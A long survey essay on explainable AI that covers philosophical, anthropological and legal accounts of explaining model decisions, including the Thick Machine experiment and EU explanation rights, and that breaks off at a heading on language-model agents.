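To test the moderate claim that explanations vary with the tool, the person and the context, researchers could plant a known rule in a model, give different groups different tools, and see what each group reports. If nearly everyone found the rule, whatever their background, this would suggest that the person and context contributed little in that case. The two-flag rule is already close to a planted rule, since the bank wrote it before anyone ran LIME on it.

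The stronger claim is that nothing definite exists to explain until people start explaining. Evidence against this is hard to imagine. Disagreement between groups would fit the theory, and Morreale and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues' finding that one small network can have many incompatible explanations. But agreement would also fit, because the theory allows explanations to gain credibility when several methods converge. The planted rule would not settle the matter either, because a follower of Barad could say that planting it was another practice that drew boundaries.

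A theory that fits every outcome can still be true, and philosophers often defend theories of knowledge on other grounds. But the comparison with physics doesn't strongly support this one. In the two-slit experiment, measuring the particle's path changes the pattern on the screen. Running a stored model on a loan application doesn't change the model's weights, and anyone who repeats the run under the same conditions gets the same output. The researcher's tools do affect which facts people notice and how they describe them, but this is a much more familiar kind of dependence than the one Bohr discovered.

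The design proposals are easier to test than the metaphysics. Developers could show some people several conflicting explanations and others only one, then check which group more often notices a problem deliberately hidden in the training data. If the conflicting explanations only confused people, that would be a reason not to build the interface, whatever the merits of agential realism.

### Winks, twitches and Facebook reactions

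The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz began with people's actions rather than their instruments. In *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), he borrowed an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink includes only the contraction of an eyelid, while a thick description involves interpreting whether the person was flirting, sharing a secret, making fun of someone else's wink or just had something in their eye. These may all involve the same movement, so describing the muscles more precisely would not distinguish between them.

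Geertz argued against the ethnoscientists, anthropologists who wanted to write out the rules of a culture as a kind of algorithm. Anyone who followed the rules, such as those for ordering a drink, could "pass for a native". Geertz called the search for such rules explanation and contrasted it with explication, which means constructing a reading of the several layers of meaning in a situation. He did not expect the reading of one situation to supply rules for others.

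Munk, Olesen and Jacomy (2022), in *The Thick Machine*, tested what machine learning could contribute to explication. Facebook introduced five alternatives to the "like" in 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Like a wink, a "haha" can express amusement, contempt or despair. The task was to guess a person's reaction to a post from the comment they had written under it.

The data came from 71,000 public Facebook pages in Denmark. Munk and colleagues paired posts with comments by people who had also reacted to the post, and kept the pairs in which both texts had at least 50 characters. This left 700,000 pairs. "Love" was by far the most common reaction, so they deleted pairs at random until each of the five reactions had 35,000, or 175,000 in total. A random guess would then be right 20% of the time.

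They trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 80% of the pairs. Its input was an unordered list of the words in each comment, with more weight given to words that were frequent in that comment but rare elsewhere. It predicted the right reaction for 51% of the comments it had not seen.

The human players were members of the researchers' laboratory, all trained ethnographers and experienced Facebook users. They played on a home-made arcade machine with emoji buttons and green text on a black screen, which was meant to remove some of the context that Facebook normally provides. Over five days they made 188 guesses and were right 52% of the time. With so few guesses, that figure could easily be off by about seven percentage points either way.

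| Result | Network | Players |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 51% | 52% |
| "Wow" reactions guessed correctly | 44% | 25% |
| Guesses of "love" that were correct | 54% | 37% |
| "Angry" guessed instead of "sad" | 22% | 22% |
| "Wow" mistaken for "haha" | 16% | 3% |

Munk and colleagues judged the results as three different games. If the aim is to react as Facebook users do, which is what an ethnoscientist would want, both the network and the players did badly. If the aim is to make the same mistakes as the players, the network partly succeeded. For example, both often mistook sadness for anger, and neither often confused love with anger. Unlike the network, the players guessed "love" too often, probably because it is far more common on Facebook than in the balanced data.

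Even a perfect score would not have satisfied the ethnoscientists, because nobody could have worked out the cultural rules from the network's weights. The last game aims to find situations worth a thick description, which does not require such rules. For this purpose, Munk and colleagues valued the network's failures more than its successes.

Munk and colleagues reasoned that the network succeeds when the meaning is obvious. Under a post about stocks of road salt, someone told the authorities to cut the crap and make people learn to drive. The network correctly predicted an "angry" reaction, and an ethnographer would have little to add. But when a page reported that the driver in a car crash had died, someone commented that it was "pretty bad after all" and reacted with "haha", where the network had predicted "sad". Another person said they would definitely run through a pile of autumn leaves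 and also reacted with "haha", where the network had predicted "love". Munk and colleagues speculate that this person may have felt childish admitting it, but they leave it to an ethnographer to find out.

The opacity of the network matters less for this purpose, because an ethnographer who uses it to choose what to study doesn't need to know how it reached its predictions. Munk and colleagues add that ethnographers cannot fully explain their own moments of insight either. Ethnographers check an interpretation afterwards, for example by discussing it with the people concerned, and Munk and colleagues compare this to post hoc explanation in machine learning.

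### Does failure mean that a situation is deep?

The experiment depends on treating the network's errors as signs of ambiguity, but the network could also have failed because it ignored word order and saw only the comment, while the players also saw the post. Munk and colleagues acknowledge that another method might have got some of the failed cases right, since programs trained specifically to detect satire had done well. A modern language model would probably do better too. The list of supposedly deep situations would then get shorter, even though what Danish people meant had not changed.

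Successful prediction also doesn't show that the meaning is clear. The network could correctly predict that a sarcastic comment goes with "haha" without revealing whether the person was amused or contemptuous. Geertz would still want to know which, just as he would want to know what kind of wink a movement of the eyelid was.

The published examples can't settle this. Munk and colleagues picked five successes and five failures at random, and all five failures were "haha" reactions, so they show little about failures with the other four reactions. The network would also have failed on about 17,000 of the 35,000 comments kept for testing, which is a lot for an ethnographer to read. A better test would be to have people who didn't know the network's predictions rate how ambiguous each comment was, and then check whether the network failed more often on the ambiguous ones. Munk reports in his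 own summary of *The thick machine* that Jill Rettberg has reproduced the approach on other datasets and argues that it works as a general method for the humanities.

The Thick Machine is unusual as a contribution to XAI because it aims to interpret the behaviour of Facebook users, and uses the network only to help find behaviour that needs interpreting. The experiment therefore gives little support to the view that explaining a network's output always requires interpretation. It does support the more modest view that someone can make good use of a model without explaining it.

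### What counts before anyone counts

In *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning*, the legal scholar Hildebrandt (2023) applies explication to the models themselves. Hildebrandt argues that people have to decide what something counts as before they can count it. To count the cups in a building, someone has to decide whether to include soup cups or espresso glasses. The right answer depends on what the number is for. Once people have the number, they easily forget that anyone made these decisions.

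In machine learning, the decisions concern proxies, measurable things that stand in for what developers care about. A lender cares about inability to repay, which no record shows directly. In an invented version of the loan example, the developers might label past borrowers as bad risks if they missed three payments in a year. A borrower who missed three payments because of a hospital stay and then paid everything back would count as a bad risk. People the bank had refused would have no repayment record, so the data would not show which of them would have repaid.

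Developers call the data they treat as correct the "ground truth". Hildebrandt points out that a learning algorithm cannot detect whether the ground truth is complete or relevant, and fits its function to the labels either way. A model can therefore score highly for accuracy and still fail at the job people want it for. Hildebrandt cites research by Medvedeva and colleagues on programs that supposedly predict the outcomes of court cases. The training texts contained information about the outcome, so the programs were identifying decisions rather than predicting them.

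Labelling can also hide disagreement. When radiologists label X-rays, they sometimes disagree with each other or with their own earlier labels. Developers have techniques to reconcile these differences, but Hildebrandt thinks the disagreement may be the key to the problem. Disagreement is also more direct evidence of ambiguity than a network's errors are, because it comes from people interpreting the same thing.

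Hildebrandt concludes that explanations should focus on how developers chose the proxies rather than on the mathematical operations inside the model. Hildebrandt thinks such explanations would give people the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that European data protection law requires. People who stand to gain or lose should be able to contest how the proxies represent them and take part in choosing the proxies.

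Most XAI methods don't address whether the thing a model predicts is sensibly defined. SHAP can show how much an applicant's debt contributed to a risk score, but not whether three missed payments are a sensible definition of risk. A more accurate attribution wouldn't help, because it would still explain the score without examining that definition.

Concentrating on proxies *instead of* the model's workings is harder to defend. An applicant can't learn from an account of the labels which of their circumstances led to the refusal, because equally accurate models can rely on different ones. Someone has to examine or experiment with the model to find out. Many questions about proxies are also questions of fact. The bank can check whether people who miss three payments usually fail to repay, and Hildebrandt agrees that proxies need empirical testing. Such testing can't settle whether the hospital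 patient deserves to count as a bad risk, and Hildebrandt's argument is strongest on that question.

Hildebrandt also finds a practical use for the Thick Machine's approach. If fraud-detection software marks someone as an outlier, investigators should treat the result as a sign that the usual patterns do not fit, rather than as grounds for suspicion, and find out what the person was doing. In the case of the hospital patient, too, a conversation could reveal what is missing from the payment record.

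### Simondon's open machine

People may understand a system and still be unable to do anything about it. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, writing in 1958, wanted a "technical culture" in which people would know how machines work and help to keep developing them. He favoured open machines, which people can adjust, repair and extend, over closed ones that run automatically with little involvement from their users.

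Morato, Viana and Reigeluth (2025), in *Openness and Closure*, ask whether XAI could help to build such a culture, and use credit as an example. An explainable system would show an applicant which factors affected their score, how the bank weighed them and where the data came from. The applicant could then simulate other scenarios, such as a higher income, and might negotiate with the bank, join others in demanding new rules, or even question whether banks should automate these decisions at all.

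Morato and colleagues are cautious about how far XAI goes in this direction. Most XAI methods do not let users modify a system, and many platforms try to stop people from gaming their systems. Explanations can also create an illusion of understanding, or widen the gap between experts and everyone else. In the credit example, the explanation goes no further than the simulated scenarios. The applicant can negotiate only if the bank is willing to listen, and can force a change of rules only with the help of other people or the law.

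## What must an explanation do for the people a decision affects?

An applicant refused by a bank may have a right to an explanation even if they can't make the bank change its rules. What the explanation should contain depends on whether they want to reapply, contest the refusal or just understand what happened.

If a doctor recommends surgery after an AI system has read a patient's scan, the patient can still refuse, so she needs to know how far to trust the reading. A defendant who may stay in custody partly because of a risk score needs to be able to challenge the score, for instance by showing that it includes an arrest that ended in an acquittal.

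People in these positions may want an account of the mechanism, which tells them how the system got from their data to its output. They may want a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the decision was right. Or they may want an intelligible account, which they can follow and connect with what they already know, even if it doesn't describe the mechanism or justify the decision.

### Explaining without opening the black box

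In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023), the sociologist Esposito puts intelligibility first, building on Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication. Luhmann held that listeners make their own sense of what a speaker says, without access to the speaker's thoughts. If they are puzzled, the speaker can explain by rephrasing and adding whatever they need. The explanation succeeds if they understand enough to "respond, object, elaborate".

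A loan officer can explain why she turned someone down without describing what happened in her brain. Esposito thinks people apply a double standard if they accept this from her but expect an algorithm to reveal its inner processes. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Esposito lists four forms that reasons can take. A bank could give an applicant a convention ("these things happen"), a story about what became of earlier borrowers in the same position, a code such as its lending policy, or a technical account of how the score works. The right choice depends on the social setting.

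Esposito argues that developers can make a model explainable without giving up accuracy, although many researchers believe they must give up some. In Esposito's account, a separate process can produce the explanation after the model has done its work, as post hoc methods already do. Esposito accepts that the information these methods give users will in most cases differ from the information the machine used.

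Esposito is right that people can explain a model without making it transparent, as counterfactual explanations show. But if a bank falsely told an applicant that its model refuses everyone with high debt, the applicant could still respond, object and elaborate, even though they would be objecting to a rule the bank does not have. Esposito wants explanations to give people a form of control, so the explanations must match the model's behaviour at least in the respects people want to control.

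The comparison with the loan officer is also weaker than it looks, because her colleagues can question her, compare her reasons with her other decisions, and trust her less if she lies. A program that generates explanations of a lending model has no reputation to protect, so someone has to compare its explanations with what the model does.

### Explaining what surrounds the model

Kasirzadeh's *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) describes an imaginary job applicant, Nora, who wants to know why an algorithm recommended rejecting her although she is competent. She wants a true explanation, not a "just-so story" that arranges the events into an intelligible whole.

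Most XAI methods would explain Nora's rejection by citing her own features. They might report which features correlate with rejection, which ones caused it, or how she differs from a similar candidate who got the job. Kasirzadeh adds three kinds of explanation that cite the developers' choices: whom they included in the training data, which features they used to represent a candidate, and what mathematical goal they set. If the developers wanted the algorithm to pick people who were unlikely to quit, that goal is part of the reason it rejected Nora.

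All these choices involve value judgements, so Kasirzadeh's framework links each kind of explanation to the values behind it and to the people who should examine those values. These people include ethicists and social scientists as well as developers and applicants. Suppose Nora has overcome extremely difficult circumstances, and her society thinks this should count in hiring, but none of the measured features reflects it. A list of feature weights would not reveal the omission, because a missing feature has no weight. Hildebrandt's argument about proxies leads to a similar conclusion.

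Kasirzadeh also claims that if the algorithm rejected Nora because she is a woman, citing her gender would not be a good explanation, even if it were true and she understood it, because gender should not have counted. This confuses explanation with justification. Her gender doesn't justify the rejection, but Nora would still want the explanation because she could use it in court.

In *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024), Andrew Smart and Kasirzadeh look beyond the model to the society in which people build and use it. Their main example is an algorithm for allocating healthcare that disadvantaged Black patients. Its developers had used the cost of a patient's care to measure the patient's need. But American healthcare providers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Smart and Kasirzadeh call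 an explanation that cites such social arrangements "socio-structural". It is still causal, but many of the causes lie outside the model. It could give a patient grounds to object to the whole scheme, though she might not learn from it what would have changed the decision in her own case.

In *Putting Explainable AI in Context* (2022), Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning argue that doctors need to know why they should rely on a system in practice, and that neither an accuracy score nor an explanation of each output is enough. An "institutional explanation" would cover the assumptions built into the system, how its developers measured accuracy, and how the institutions that build and use it audit it for bias and failures. A doctor could give a plain version to the patient who is considering surgery, such as that the hospital had tested the system on people of her age. That would help justify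 trusting the system in general, but not any particular reading. An institutional explanation would be much less useful to the loan applicant, who could learn that the bank audits its model every year and still not know what had counted against them.

General assurances are no better for a defendant. Kasirzadeh describes the real case of Mr. Coella, a 96-year-old man who was charged with speeding in a Rhode Island school zone. He told the court that he had been driving his 63-year-old son, who had cancer, to the doctor. The judge called him "a good man" and dismissed the case. Kasirzadeh doubts that anyone could teach a neural network to recognise what moved the judge. Mr. Coella benefited from telling the court something that his driving record did not show. A defendant with a risk score needs the same opportunity, and to use it he has to know what the score already takes into account. However,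 judges who respond to stories can be inconsistent, and a less appealing driver with the same excuse might have been fined.

### The harm of not being able to make sense of it

Even people who have no further decision to make or contest may suffer if they can't understand what happened to them. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (*Hidden Risks*, 2025) call this "hermeneutic harm", which they define as emotional and psychological pain from a "prolonged inability to make sense of an event" in one's life. They treat it as a secondary harm, like the trauma that follows a mugging, because it arises when someone tries to deal with an earlier harm.

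Their account of how people make sense of events comes from psychology. People have general expectations about how the world works and how others should treat them, which psychologists call global meaning. They also interpret each particular event, and psychologists call this interpretation situational meaning. When the two conflict, people can reinterpret the event or revise their expectations. A refused applicant who believes that banks reward careful people might conclude that the bank made a mistake, or that being careful matters less than they had thought. Hermeneutic harm can occur when neither response resolves the conflict for a long time. One example is Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered in South Africa under apartheid. She told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission: "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

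Rebera and colleagues compare three imaginary refusals. In one, a highly qualified job applicant learns that an AI system rejected him and that no one can say why. In another, a bank refuses a loan to the owner of a small business and emails her a huge data file that she doesn't know how to open. She then meets the bank's IT team, who can list many of the features the model used but can't say how her circumstances affected the result. In the third, a bank manager goes through the application with her, explains the refusal honestly, answers her objections and suggests other sources of credit. The owner still has no loan, but she has a good chance of making sense of what happened.

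XAI could help in all these cases, and Rebera and colleagues suggest that it could provide contrastive answers in ordinary language. But they think the manager's manner matters as well as the information she gives, because it shows the owner that the bank respects her. They doubt that an AI system could meet all the expectations people have about how others should treat them.

They also argue that hermeneutic harm could occur even with full transparency. Suppose a self-driving car calculates that stopping for a pedestrian would cause a pile-up, so it hits and severely injures the pedestrian. The victim might know exactly why the car did this and still be unable to accept that anyone should be subject to such a calculation. Manufacturers could program cars to follow different moral rules, but people disagree about whether it is right to sacrifice one person for several others, so any rule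 would violate somebody's expectations.

This shows that a complete explanation may not bring peace of mind, but it's less clear that the pedestrian has failed to make sense of anything, since they seem to understand the event and object to it. Rebera and colleagues describe both bafflement and outrage as conflicts between expectation and experience, but a baffled person needs a better explanation, while an outraged person may need compensation or a change in how cars behave. The pedestrian might feel the same outrage at a human driver who had made the same calculation. Rebera and colleagues accept that hermeneutic harm isn't new and claim only that AI can cause it and increases the risk. Their AI cases are fictional, so they don't show how often AI causes this harm.

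In *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2021), Coeckelbergh calls the responsibility for making sense of AI "hermeneutic responsibility", and treats narrative responsibility as one form of it. He distinguishes hermeneutic responsibility from causal responsibility, which means having brought something about, and from moral responsibility, which in his view includes answering to the people one's actions affect. Machine learning provides correlations and probabilities, but Coeckelbergh argues that people are always responsible for making sense of the results, even though technology also shapes the meanings they find. If they don't do this, technology will end up determining their stories for them.

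The defendant's "high risk" score is a statistic about people with similar records, but people can easily turn it into a story about what sort of man he is. A judge who takes narrative responsibility seriously would ask whether that story fits the defendant. But if making sense of AI is everyone's task, much of the work may fall on the applicant the bank refused, who knows least about the system. Coeckelbergh asks to whom the developers and users of AI are responsible, which offers a fairer way to divide the work. If the bank has to answer to its applicants, it should do most of the explaining.

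### What European law requires

The leading European ruling on such explanations concerns a customer known as CK. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused her a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

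CK went to court in Austria, where a court-appointed expert thought she should receive the data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a year's worth of other scores so that she could check the answer. The company argued that it had to protect its trade secrets.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union began with the word "meaningful", whose connotations vary between language versions of the regulation. The Dutch and Portuguese words emphasise usefulness, the Spanish and Polish ones emphasise importance, and the English and German ones can refer to either the intelligibility or the value of the information. The court decided that these meanings complement one another, so an explanation can't satisfy the law just by being useful or just by being intelligible.

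The judges ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and a company can't excuse itself by saying its system is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. They said the main purpose of the right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision.

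CK can therefore demand an intelligible account of the mechanism. The judges agreed with Esposito that a company need not disclose its whole algorithm, but the words "actually applied" rule out an easily understood account of a different procedure. If the company's real assessment differed from the one it described to CK, it has to explain how it reached the real result. This could be a problem for a bank that relies on LIME, since a surrogate that imitates the model badly may not reflect the principles the bank actually applied.

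The explanation doesn't have to show that those principles were good. CK can argue about that once she knows what they were. She may not be able to check the explanation herself, because a company that claims a trade secret can submit the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, in Article 86. Its wording differs from the GDPR's in several ways:

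| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Ones based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the effects are similarly serious and the person considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who has to explain | The organisation that controls the data processing | The organisation that uses the AI system |
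| What it has to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The AI system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |

"The main elements of the decision" could mean the factors that caused the outcome or the grounds on which the organisation relied. Under either reading, Article 86 focuses more than the GDPR ruling on how the organisation reached its decision, and less on the model's mechanism. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful", so it has to be intelligible, but again the organisation does not have to prove that the decision was justified. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It will probably matter most when an official makes the final decision with the help of an AI system.

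Article 86 covers people like the refused loan applicant, because systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. It probably doesn't cover the patient, because it applies only to the uses listed in one annex to the Act, and AI in medical devices usually counts as high-risk under separate product-safety rules.

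It is uncertain whether the applicant could already use Article 86 in December 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. However, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement concerns Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has Article 86 in a later chapter. This suggests that the right has applied since August 2026, like most of the Act. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed too, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system yet. Until a court settles the point, an applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR if the decision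 was fully automated.

### Could the explanations be ethically worthless?

These rights are of little use if no one can produce a good explanation. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that post hoc explanations of individual outputs, such as those from LIME and SHAP, are unlikely to have any ethical value. The argument depends on whether people can check an output in some other way. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is right, so the doctor and patient have no ethical need to know which features it used. But nobody can verify that a hiring system chose the best candidate, because someone it rejected might have done better.

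In the hiring case, people need to judge the considerations behind the choice, and Robbins thinks post hoc methods can't reveal them reliably. Using such a method is like asking outsiders to work out a hiring committee's reasons from the applications and the result, without speaking to the committee. Robbins also compares an explanation to a translation from a language nobody can read, because nobody can tell whether either is accurate.

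Suppose a loan officer wants to check that a model does not discriminate by race. The model might use a combination of other features that stands in for race and that no one would recognise, so the officer would see nothing wrong in the explanation. Robbins also cites a study in which people with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning found SHAP's explanations confusing and did not make better classifications with them. Robbins recommends avoiding black-box models wherever people need to understand the result. A bank could instead use a decision tree, which anyone can follow from the application to the decision.

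The point about race shows that a post hoc explanation can't rule out discrimination by a model, but it can still provide evidence of it. If SHAP gives a large weight to an applicant's postcode, a regulator has a reason to change only the postcode, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. The regulator doesn't need to read the network's "language" to do this. An explanation that helps someone find discrimination has some ethical value, even if it misses other cases.

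Robbins mainly considers the people who use a system, such as the loan officer. CK was the person being scored, and knowing which changes to her data would have produced a different score would have helped her contest it. Independent checks are also available less often than the mole example suggests. If a judge keeps a defendant in custody because of a risk score, no one can find out whether he would have offended if released.

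### A good story about a bad decision

An explanation may also satisfy people so much that they accept a decision they ought to challenge. Rebera and colleagues write that when someone tries to make sense of an event, the truth of a coherent account is "of secondary importance", although they add that a wildly untrue account is more likely to conflict with the person's other beliefs. They also say that the business owner might make sense of the refusal even if she thought the bank's criteria were unfair. The bank manager in their example is honest, but a dishonest manager with the same good manners and the same photographs on her desk might have reassured the owner just as well.

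CK had good reason to doubt what Dun & Bradstreet told her, because a very good credit score doesn't explain a refusal. If the company had sent her a more plausible falsehood, for instance that she had moved house too often, she might have believed it and given up.

True explanations can also hide things. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, a company tells someone that it would have approved their credit card application if they had been John's age and earned his salary. Almost anyone can understand this, but Kasirzadeh warns that companies could use such comparisons to avoid mentioning factors that mattered more.

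Rebera and colleagues can reply that helping people make sense of events is only one purpose of an explanation. They acknowledge that a clear explanation doesn't make a discriminatory decision any less discriminatory. Esposito similarly says that a successful explanation doesn't guarantee that people will use the results well. But an explanation that gives an applicant peace of mind may also stop them from asking questions, and they can't contest an unjust decision unless they keep asking. The applicant usually can't tell from the explanation alone whether the decision was just, so an independent body needs to be able to compare what the bank says with what its model does. The bank manager could also tell the business owner which criteria she might reasonably dispute and where to complain.

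## Can a model's output be explained by reasons?

People usually explain human actions by giving reasons, as a bank manager does when defending the bank's criteria. In Weber's example, a man chopping wood wants a warm house and believes that a fire will give him one. A passer-by who knows this can understand what he is doing and judge whether it is sensible. If models had reasons too, an applicant could learn in one sentence why a model refused a loan, and could dispute that reason.

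It is less obvious that a computer has beliefs and desires. But some philosophers have described ways to assign them to a thing based on its behavior, without first deciding whether it has a mind.

### The intentional stance and radical interpretation

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* describes how Dennett compared it with two other strategies. People taking the physical stance predict behaviour using the laws of physics and what they know about the thing's material. When they take the design stance, they use what its parts are for, as when someone consults a diagram of a chainsaw.

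Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Its opponent can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules and the positions of the pieces. The opponent then ranks the 20 or 30 legal moves by how well they serve that goal, and expects one from near the top. Someone who traced the electrons or the millions of lines of code might predict the move more accurately, but doing so would take far too long. For Dennett, anything people can usefully predict in this way, across a wide range of behaviour, is an intentional system, and its beliefs don't also have to exist as separate items inside it.

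In radical interpretation, which Donald Davidson named in 1973, an interpreter observes only what someone says and does, and has to work out their beliefs, their desires and the meanings of their words together. Almost any behaviour would fit some set of bizarre beliefs, so Davidson required the interpreter to be charitable, assuming as far as possible that the person is consistent and mostly right. David Lewis gave the interpreter more evidence. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how to get from those facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings.

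The difference matters because the same behaviour can fit more than one interpretation. One interpreter might think the two-flag lending model wants to avoid bad debts and believes people with both flags won't repay. Another might think it wants to keep credit from the poor and believes people with both flags are poor. Both accounts correctly predict all four possible outputs. Charity favours the first only if the interpreter already thinks avoiding bad debts is the more sensible aim for a lender. Neither account predicts better than the rule itself, so the intentional stance doesn't save effort in this case.

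### When are reasons enough to judge a decision?

The intentional stance is more useful for a network whose rule nobody can read. Zerilli argues that people can often judge whether such a system's decision was justified if they have an explanation with two features. The first is an intentional structure, meaning that the explanation presents the output as what something with certain beliefs and goals would do. The second is that it tracks the system's behaviour well enough for people to predict outputs for new inputs much better than chance. The explanation need not be complete or describe the real computation.

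Part of the argument is about equal treatment and resembles Esposito's comparison with the loan officer. Zerilli thinks people should normally hold a neural network to the same standards as the parole officer it replaces. Brains and neural networks are also both too complex for anyone to follow step by step.

Zerilli also defends such explanations without relying on the comparison. Suppose a council bans tall buildings. Residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority than from scans of every councillor's brain during the vote. People can understand a short explanation, and successful predictions help to verify that the factors it cites influenced the decision. Prediction alone isn't enough, since someone could simulate an agent perfectly and still not know why it acted.

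In a network that scores prisoners for parole, some of the beliefs might be facts that people feed in, such as a prisoner's age. Others might be generalisations the network has learned, for instance that a prisoner is high-risk if the offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness and the prisoner is over 21. If that were the only generalisation, anyone could predict that an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 would count as low-risk. Zerilli cites research by Dressel and Farid on a real risk tool that used 137 variables, yet was predictable from little more than an offender's age and number of previous convictions. The network's desires are much less interesting than its beliefs, because it only "wants" to assign scores.

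In another example, LIME revealed that a classifier used snow in the picture to distinguish wolves from huskies. Zerilli restates this as reasoning: snow indicates a wolf, this picture has snow, so it shows a wolf. Anyone can see that this is a bad reason without knowing how the network computed its output.

The example also works without beliefs. "The network outputs 'wolf' when it detects snow" is equally short and yields the same predictions. Zerilli accepts that explanations in other vocabularies can be good enough if they are brief and predict accurately. The argument therefore supports short, predictive explanations, whether or not they refer to reasons.

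Tracking behaviour can also be too weak a test. Suppose a parole model's inputs include criminal history and age, which correlate with race, but not race itself. An explanation that cites race might predict the scores well. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it picks up a real pattern. A defendant who relied on it could lose his case once the developers showed that race was not an input, even if he had good grounds to complain of indirect discrimination.

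Zerilli asks for a deeper explanation when the short one doesn't predict reliably, when engineers need to fix a malfunction, and when the system is very simple, perhaps because what such a system does hardly amounts to making a decision. The two-flag rule would be an example of a very simple system, and a full account of it is easy to give.

The hardest case is when people know what the system relied on but can't tell whether it was a good reason. For example, a system might find that pneumonia patients with asthma recover more often. This is probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively, so it would be dangerous to conclude that these patients need less care. Doctors have the background knowledge to explain this correlation, but there are others that nobody can explain.

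### Reasons that help to resolve a disagreement

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons a more specific role. The example of April, the applicant whom a hiring system ranks low, comes from this paper. In one version, a manager called Herbert ranks her among his top three candidates, but the system does not. The system may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so it would be arbitrary for him to follow either ranking.

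Baum and colleagues argue that this also affects whether anyone is to blame. People are morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant description. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he may have no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. Saying that he and the system usually agree wouldn't help, because a system that is useful only when it agrees with him is pointless.

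The explanation he needs would cite the system's motivating reasons. A motivating reason is what someone acts on, whether or not it is true, while a normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. A person who eats spinach because they wrongly think it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason but no corresponding normative reason. Baum and colleagues apply the idea to machines by treating a motivating reason as information that plays a certain role in producing the output, whether or not the machine is aware of it.

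They also want the explanation to include each reason's role and strength. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. Herbert might learn from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April without the bribe. He still wouldn't know whether the bribe had cancelled out the benefit of her degree, counted against her character, or both. He might accept one of these reasons but not the other.

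This is hard for methods that only observe inputs and outputs. In a hypothetical scoring system, a Yale degree alone adds 2 points, a bribe alone subtracts 1, and the two together subtract 1. The bribe may cancel the degree's 2 points and subtract 1 itself. Or the degree may still add 2 and the bribe still subtract 1, with a further penalty of 2 for the combination. Both readings give the same totals, so Herbert couldn't learn from the scores which considerations the system had treated as cancelled.

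Baum and colleagues recognise that some systems may contain no reasoning process to report. They suggest either building a simpler model that behaves similarly near the case in question and has steps to which people can attribute reasons, or interpreting the system's behaviour from outside. But an outside interpreter has to choose between readings like these two, and the choice could affect whether Herbert accepts the recommendation.

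### Graff's objection

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues that both proposals are mistaken about what XAI provides. Graff considers two families of theories about what it is to explain an action by a reason, and concludes that XAI fits neither.

According to causal and dispositional theories, a person's reasons for an action depend on states that cause the action or dispose the person to do it. But a motivating reason also involves a normative attitude, because the person takes something to count in favour of the action. Graff thinks it is unclear how the causal states of a black-box model could give rise to such an attitude. A vending machine, for example, rejects a coin because of the coin's weight, but it doesn't regard the weight as counting against the coin.

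On interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. *Reason explanation* (2004) gives a related account that focuses on the subjective nature of agency and treats explanations as answers to why-questions. According to Graff, anyone who gives such an explanation must be able to accurately answer further normative questions about the decision-maker, who must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. The man chopping wood can say why he wants a fire, but LIME cannot be used to answer why snow should matter to the wolf classifier, and it is hard to say what would make an answer correct.

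Graff concludes that causal explanations are a better model for what XAI provides, and that talk of reasons may raise false expectations and lead people to rely too much on the systems.

This is convincing for classifiers. A bank can tell an applicant why debt should count against them because it has something to lose, but the lending model has no concerns of its own. The objection weakens the vocabulary of the practical proposals more than the proposals themselves. Zerilli claims only that something in the network plays the part of a belief, and a short causal explanation could be just as useful for judging a decision. Herbert can learn that the system relied on how soon similar people left their jobs, and decide for himself how much that should matter, without supposing that the system took it to be a reason.

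### Do language-model agents have reasons?

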